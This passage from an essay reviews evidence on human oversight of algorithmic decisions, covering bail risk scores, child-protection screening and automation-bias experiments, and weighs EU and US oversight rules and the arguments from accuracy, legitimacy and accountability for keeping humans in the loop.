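Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work between people and AI in advance, too few to show a benefit. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though it can't show that dividing the work was the cause. Having an overseer repeat the machine's whole decision may therefore be a poor use of a person, even one who is good at the job.

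### Judges with a risk score

Unlike most of these experiments, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, involved decisions that changed people's lives. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A set of rules then turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges received the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

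*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge was not shown it, and in 24.5% when the judge was. The judge therefore paid some attention to the recommendation but often rejected it.

We can't easily tell whether these decisions were right because, as with parole, nobody finds out how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this, because both halves should contain about the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond. Suppose 12% of all cases in one half end in a signature bond followed by a crime, compared with 10% in the other. In the second half, the judge must have demanded cash bail from two more would-be offenders in every hundred cases. The same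 reasoning applies to people who would not have offended.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate. The score never decided cases alone, so they could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. Even so, following the score alone would clearly have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, they weighted an unnecessary demand for bail from a hundredth as bad as a mistaken release to a hundred times as bad, and the score was not clearly better than the judge at any weight. They got similar results with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, but it is much weaker than current models and was given only the same few facts as the formula.

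So the judge did better than the machine but, unlike the people classifying birds, gained nothing from using it. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, give two likely reasons in their summary of the final results. The scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and the bail decision may have mattered little, because they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

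The final results fit this explanation. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when the judge saw the scores. But across all cases, 28% of people committed a new crime when the judge had the scores and 27% when the judge didn't. Time in jail, missed court dates and racial disparities didn't change detectably either. The trial is therefore a poor test of what a judge could do with good predictions or in decisions with larger consequences.

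In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average across all the judges would have hidden this minority. A court that abolished overrides would prevent the other judges' mistakes, but it would also lose the corrections its best judges make.

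In *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether somebody will misbehave. The sample included only 62 judges, so these differences are at best suggestive of what set the better judges apart.

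### Which families to investigate

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial in a Colorado county with 4,681 children reported as possibly abused or neglected. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate, and they choose about 30%. For a random half of households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

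The score summarized the family's history but left out what the caller had just reported. Workers didn't have to use it, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills measured harm by tracking the children's later hospital visits.

| Type of hospital visit | Average visits per child without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
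| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six changes go in the right direction, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

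When the teams had the score, they seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Children in the families they decided not to investigate came to less harm later, though this result was only marginally significant. When the teams did investigate, they found injuries more often. Their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes slightly more often, which suggests that the score helped them consider the new report in light of the family's past.

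The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law didn't allow it. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that investigated children outside that 30% would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favoured the algorithm. Even so, workers who had the score appeared to do slightly better than the algorithm under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

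The evidence on equality is somewhat stronger. Relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it, with no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm. Seeing the score also seemed to reduce a racial disparity in workers' decisions. Without it, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the 60-point figure could be far off.

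This doesn't show that people can improve on every algorithm. The score wasn't meant to make the decision, and it didn't include any information about the current allegation. A program that could also read the caller's report would be much harder to improve on. But the trial involved hundreds of workers making real decisions, whereas Grimon and Mills say the early analyses of the Wisconsin trial covered a single judge. They also cite a pattern of poor overrides in other research, including a medical trial based on past cases.

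### When the overseer shares the machine's bias

People often want a human overseer to prevent discrimination as well as error. She may fail to prevent discrimination if she tends to accept the machine's advice when it fits a stereotype, a tendency Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call selective adherence in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. Suppose a fraud program wrongly accuses 50 families from the majority and 50 from a minority. An overseer who clears 60% of the majority families and 20% of the minority families corrects 40% of the errors overall, as in the parole example, but 20 majority families and 40 minority families still face a false accusation.

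Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 members of the public received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers report no evidence of automation bias, but the result does not rule out that people followed both advisers too readily. In the second experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, again with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert.

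The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, training might also reduce selective adherence. But the participants differed from those in the second experiment, which could explain the result instead, and nobody knows whether any effect of the scandal lasted.

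Professionals did worse in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some had an AI that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased.

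These people rejected nearly half of the AI's advice, so they weren't approving it automatically, but they were no more likely to reject it when the AI discriminated. This may be because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A bank employee who reads that an AI favours one applicant over another can't tell whether it would have chosen differently if their nationalities had been swapped. She would need to compare many decisions, which is a different job from approving each one.

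Using the fair AI reduced gender bias, so changing the machine did more than having a person check it. Some bias remained, and according to the European Commission's summary, participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Making a machine fairer can also backfire when a biased person uses its output. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) studies the common practice of hiding gender from an algorithm. An overseer might expect men to score 60 on a test and women 50, when both average 55. A program that ignores gender gives only the average for similar people, 55, so she has no reason to change her mind about the difference. If the program reports separate averages of 55 for men and 55 for women, she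 has to move her two estimates towards each other.

Their experiment gave a similar result. People who saw averages for men and women combined predicted that women would do worse at maths, although the women had done better. When people saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in their predictions disappeared. The results were preliminary, and no one's job depended on the predictions, but the findings suggest that testing an algorithm for bias on its own isn't enough if a person will make the final decision.

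### What a useful overseer needs

The child-protection teams knew what the caller had reported, and they knew that the algorithm's score left it out. Grimon and Mills suggest that restricting the information a machine receives could be essential if people are to add something. But it would be odd to withhold useful information just to give the overseer a purpose, because the machine might make fewer errors with it than the machine and overseer together make when the machine lacks it. Extra information can also mislead, as the out-of-state addresses did, so an overseer needs information that the machine lacks and that helps to predict the outcome.

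An overseer also needs time. In the child-protection trial, nearly all of the benefit came from complex cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. For a team of five, a discussion that long takes more than an hour of staff time. Someone who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day can hardly give each one that much time. However, the teams decided how long to spend on each case, so the benefit may have come from the type of case rather than the length of the discussion. An experiment that randomly gave overseers either two or fifteen minutes would be more convincing.

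An overseer needs the authority to override the machine, almost by definition, since *c* is zero for an overseer who can't change anything. That authority isn't enough, because the Wisconsin judges and the European professionals were also free to reject the machine's advice. Formal authority may also help little if using it is risky. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks this is partly because the recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant goes on to offend. By the same logic, a judge who overrides a harsh recommendation risks being blamed, even if she is probably right.

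Feedback should help people learn when to trust a machine, but there is less evidence for this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in a study where they learned immediately whether they were right, and much worse in studies where they didn't. Experience without good feedback may teach people very little. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Explanations made no detectable difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one.

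The child-protection workers improved without much feedback, so feedback may not always be necessary. It would be most useful to overseers whose mistakes otherwise stay hidden, such as parole boards. An agency could mix old cases of released prisoners whose later behaviour it knows among the current ones. These would give the overseers feedback and let the agency estimate *c* and *f*. The agency could also include pairs of files that differ only in the person's nationality, which would reveal discrimination that nobody can see in a single case.

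## Should rules on human oversight follow public attitudes?

European and American rules already require some human involvement in machine decisions, although nobody has settled how well overseers perform. The rules differ in what the human must do, and none simply requires a person to approve every decision.

### What the rules require

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). A bank may still let a program decide on a loan if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the customer explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the customer can ask for a human to intervene,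 give her point of view and contest the decision.

*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) describes a dispute over whether the article forbids automated decisions or only gives people a right they have to invoke. The difference matters because someone who doesn't know that a program rejected her can't invoke the right. In its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition. It also held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a bank can't necessarily escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever decision the score implies.

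Parole decisions in an EU country would probably come under a parallel article for law enforcement, also headed *Automated individual decision-making*. That article bars solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone unless a law authorizes them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on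 it, though the law can waive this for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and court decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

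The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces can use them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base by shooting down incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping the ambiguous phrase about human judgment from the 2012 version.

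In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The 2023 wording may therefore be replaced soon, if it hasn't been already. Congress may also act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

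### Did public attitudes shape these rules?

There is little evidence that experiments on public attitudes shaped these rules, and the timing makes much influence on the older ones unlikely. France barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour on automated profiles in 1978, and a 1995 EU directive contained a forerunner of Article 22 of the GDPR, but Bigman and Gray didn't publish their studies until 2018. The Pentagon's phrase about human judgment appeared in November 2012, a few months before Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons.

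The Pentagon certainly knew about the surveys when it updated its directive in 2023, because its director of emerging capabilities policy was Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had argued with Carpenter about what they meant. But Horowitz told reporters that the release was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", according to Breaking Defense, because the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

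The AI Act has a closer connection to public opinion. The European Commission's open consultation in 2020 received 1,215 contributions, 406 of them from individuals. However, respondents chose to take part and may have stronger views than other people. The law also aimed to build public trust. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that Article 14 serves this aim because people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. If so, the law is meant to change public attitudes as much as to follow them.

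Politicians can respond to public unease without citing a survey, so attitudes may have influenced these rules even though there is no direct evidence that they did. Without that evidence, though, nobody can treat the rules as a record of what the public wanted.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Researchers can measure whether people accept a machine's decision, but calling the decision acceptable is a judgement that it is justified, given its risks, who bears them and what the alternatives are. Taebi (2017) argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that governing a risky technology requires both acceptance and acceptability. Surveys can miss morally important features of a technology, while ethical analysis often leaves out the views of the people the technology affects.

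Public attitudes toward machines can be more lenient or harsher than the outcomes justify. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the women lost just as much. In the side-by-side surgery test, some participants still chose the doctor when the computer was clearly more successful, and following that preference would mean more failed operations on children.

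The fact that most people want a doctor to decide doesn't by itself show that the law should require one. The argument needs a further premise, for example that people have noticed a real defect in the machine, that ignoring their wishes would itself do harm, or that citizens are entitled to choose how the state treats them. Each premise requires different evidence, and a permissibility rating alone doesn't establish any of them.

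### Oversight as a way to get better decisions

Under Article 14, human oversight should prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. By that standard, we should require an overseer where she reduces harm and not where she adds to it. The measured effects of overseers are mixed, so the argument supports some oversight requirements and undermines others.

Public attitudes are a poor guide to whether human involvement makes decisions more accurate. People thought that a machine with a fully involved human would be the most accurate option for policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They may be right about those tasks, but on average people working with AI have done worse than the better of the two alone. A government that wants accuracy should measure it, because people's guesses will mostly reflect how much they trust officials.

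The law doesn't help much with measuring oversight either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act makes a system's provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, though the bias also depends on their work setting. A provider can add an on-screen warning, for example, but can't control how many scans a hospital gives a doctor to check in a day.

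Attitudes matter to this argument if they change what people do. Suppose doctors find 80 of every 100 cancers among the people they screen, and a program finds 90. If everyone goes to the doctor but only 85% will go to the program, the program finds only 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, assuming that the people who stay away are as likely to have cancer as the rest. Now suppose a doctor checks the program's results, and together they find 88 of every 100 cancers, but everyone attends. Adding the doctor saves lives because 88 cancers are found instead of 76.5.

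The 85% is the weak point, because hardly any of the studies provide such a figure. The liver survey came closest by asking about organ donation, but respondents were only predicting their own behaviour. A hospital could measure actual behaviour by offering both kinds of screening and counting how many people turn up for each.

### Legitimacy and consent

Even an overseer who doesn't improve accuracy might make decisions more legitimate. Legitimacy can mean that people are more willing to cooperate with the authority making the decisions, which is again a fact about people. It can also mean that the authority has a right to decide.

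If legitimacy means willingness to cooperate, the attitude studies are the right kind of evidence, but they don't clearly favour having a human in every decision. In the British permit experiment, the right to appeal mattered far more to people than how much of the decision a human made. Giving individual reasons made a machine's decision seem fairer than one by an official who gave none. These results support Article 22's right to contest a decision more than a rule that an official must sign each one.

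But if a human's presence is valuable because it reassures people, nominal control may be enough, since it seems to satisfy many of them. A government could hire someone to press "approve" and truthfully report that trust had risen. Most people would call that a deception, which suggests that we value trust that would survive if people knew how the system worked. A study could test this by telling participants how often an overseer corrects the machine and how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one, then asking again whether they want her. The fairness experiments described earlier didn't give people these figures.

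If legitimacy instead means having a right to decide, consent could provide that right, and Article 22 lets people agree to an automated decision. This respects the minority who would rather deal with a machine, whereas a general ban imposes the majority's preference on them. But consent works better for a loan than for parole, because a prisoner who has to accept a machine's decision or wait another year for a hearing isn't choosing very freely.

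Where individual consent is impossible, a legislature can decide on everyone's behalf. It seems reasonable for citizens to choose a procedure they prefer even if it is slower or slightly less accurate, as they do with juries. But they should know how large the drawbacks are, which few surveys mention, and they should be the ones who bear them. If voters choose human judges and more people are wrongly detained as a result, the harm falls mostly on people other than those voters.

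When the human and the machine are equally good, following public preference does little harm, and the fact that 93% chose the doctor is a strong reason to provide one. As the machine's advantage grows, following that preference becomes harder to justify. Most participants in the surgery test seem to have agreed, since they switched to the computer.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

A different argument is that people have a right to a human decision maker, whatever the effect on accuracy or public trust. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers whether such a right could rest on accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about individuals, or harms to third parties. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

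Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, where "calibrated" describes the machine, not the person relying on it. A prisoner could then challenge a program used in parole decisions for being inaccurate or discriminatory, but not merely because it is a program. The proposal has some appeal because a human official can also ignore what a prisoner says or give reasons that weren't the real ones. If the prisoner needs a hearing and a decision that somebody can check, it isn't obvious that a human decider guarantees either.

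In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson had already defended human judgment in a way that avoids most of these points. They accept that the argument from better outcomes will weaken as machines improve, and argue from equality instead. In a democracy, they say, the people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, as jurors are. A juror knows that she could have been the defendant. Because a machine can't be in that position, they think the legal system won't be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants.

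This reason for wanting a human doesn't depend on the person being more accurate, empathetic or popular than a machine, but it applies to fewer decisions than its supporters might like. It fits juries best. It fits parole boards less well, since few of their members will ever face one. It hardly applies to surgery, where the doctor isn't exercising political power over the patient. It also requires a person who actually judges the case, so an official who approves a machine's recommendation without reading the file would not satisfy it.

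Some people would say the point of having a human is simply that somebody should be able to say "I decided this". Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he was a US Army Ranger. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement, and he authorized his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

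Ramos concludes that humans should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat because AI "computes; it does not judge". But his story is weak evidence that humans judge better. He had every advantage and still got it wrong, and he accepts that a system that flagged contradictions might have helped. The story is better evidence that it is useful to have someone who can answer for a mistake, since his commander could ask what he knew and why he fired, and could punish him or change his training.

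People may be owed somebody who answers for a death even if they don't ask for one. That argument doesn't need a majority behind it, any more than the right to a fair trial does. The attitude studies give it only modest support. Promising that officers would be accountable made no detectable difference to how many people chose the autonomous drone, so campaigners can't assume that everyone who wants a human in charge wants one so that somebody is accountable.

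### When the overseer only takes the blame

A rule that provides somebody to blame may lead people to blame the wrong person. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organization behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

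One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light in the control room had gone out when a valve received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but the people who designed the light had made those mistakes much more likely.

Whether an overseer deserves blame depends on what she could have known and done. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an account by Sterz and colleagues of what makes an overseer effective. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. These conditions also seem a fair test of responsibility, since it would be hard to blame someone for missing an error she had no way to see.

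Many overseers would fail that test because they lack time. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants often tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective.

The same problem could have much worse results in war. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not amount to control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If Ramos had had ten seconds to approve a target that a program had picked, he could still have called the decision his, but this would have been much less true.

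Public attitudes could make the problem worse. In the studies of moral advisers, people said they would blame somebody more for following an AI's advice than a human's. An overseer who goes along with a faulty machine may therefore get more than her share of the blame, and the company that sold it less than its share. If the law requires a human who can answer for a decision, it also has to give her the means to make that decision. It has to hold the people who chose and built the machine responsible for their part, too.

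### Overseeing the institution

Green (2022) thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm even when nobody blames the overseer. He examined 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then legitimize flawed algorithms, in his view, by creating a false sense of security. For example, when critics complain that a parole program is unreliable, the agency can reply that a board makes the final decision.

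The attitude studies strengthen this objection. In the rash experiment, people valued a clinician's presence even though they weren't told that she would check the diagnosis. If having a human present leads people to accept a good system, it can also lead them to accept a bad one.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. Public attitudes would therefore count, but people would be judging a particular system whose performance they could examine, which is much better than asking them about an imaginary CompNet. But few citizens have time to read an evaluation of a parole program,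 and those who take part may not be typical.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) agrees that overseers are unreliable, whether from incompetence or bad incentives. But democracies have long had the same problem with officials, and they deal with it by building distrust into their institutions. Laux would do the same for overseers, for example by making them justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve, having them decide in groups and letting courts review what they do.

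Suppose two people like the overseer in the earlier parole example check biometric matches, roughly as the AI Act's two-person rule requires. Each catches 40% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of right ones. If they judge independently, both will miss a false match 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, compared with 60% for one person alone. They will also reject about 6% of true matches instead of 3%. That is probably a good trade if a false match means arresting an innocent person. But the second person adds much less if both tend to believe the machine for the same reasons.

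Green and Laux both want to stop relying on one conscientious person, but Green focuses more on the decision to adopt a system, while Laux, writing about a law that already requires overseers, tries to make those overseers effective. An agency could take both approaches. In combat there may be no time for a second opinion or a written justification, so most of the useful oversight would have to happen earlier, when officials decide which weapons to build and where to use them. The Pentagon's senior reviews are already a form of institutional oversight, but they don't include the public approval that Green wants.
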